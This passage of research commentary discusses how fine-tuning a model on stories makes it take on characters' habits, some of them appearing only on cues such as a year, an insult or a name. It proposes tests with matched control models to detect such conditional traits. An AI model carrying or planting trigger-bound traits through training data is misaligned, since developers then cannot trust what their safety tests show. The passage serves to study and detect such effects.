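The persona selection model explains the Terminator and Hitler results better than the bee results, because the first two involve known figures. No familiar kind of person talks about bees when told not to do something, and stories about other people are not direct evidence of what the assistant is like.

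*Story Imprinting* therefore proposes that fine-tuning attaches a habit to an internal state of the model, such as the state produced by a polite helper who has just been insulted. The habit then appears in any conversation that produces a similar enough state. This fits the affinity effect, but the paper gives no way to measure similarity in advance, so any transfer can count as a sign that the states were similar. Researchers could test the idea more easily with an independent measure, for example by recording each character's position on the Assistant Axis before training and using it to predict which habits the assistant will pick up.

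The two accounts may also be compatible. A model could learn from the stories that polite helpers talk about bees, and the assistant would then talk about bees because it is a polite helper too. In that case, pretraining would supply the kinds of persona, and fine-tuning could attach new habits to them. This would extend the persona selection model, which is mainly about existing personas.

### Checking a model after role-play training

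A model fine-tuned on "Far Harbour" may show a trait only when it plays Crane or meets a cue from the training data, such as the year 1911, an insult or Crane's name. Developers should therefore extend Wren's safety test to include Crane's role and these cues.

The developer also needs a suitable comparison. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, characters argued about whether to help people alive today or protect future generations. Untuned GPT-4.1 chose a charity for future generations 16 per cent of the time. This rose to 69 per cent after training on stories in which characters from elite universities and those from other universities were equally likely to take either side. It was 72 per cent when the elite characters in the training stories favoured future generations, and 45 per cent when they favoured people alive today.

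Nearly all of the increase to 72 per cent came from training on the stories at all, but comparing the result only with the untuned model would make it look like a huge effect of elite characters. To find out whether Crane has changed the assistant, the developer should therefore train a second model on the same number of scenes without him and compare the two.
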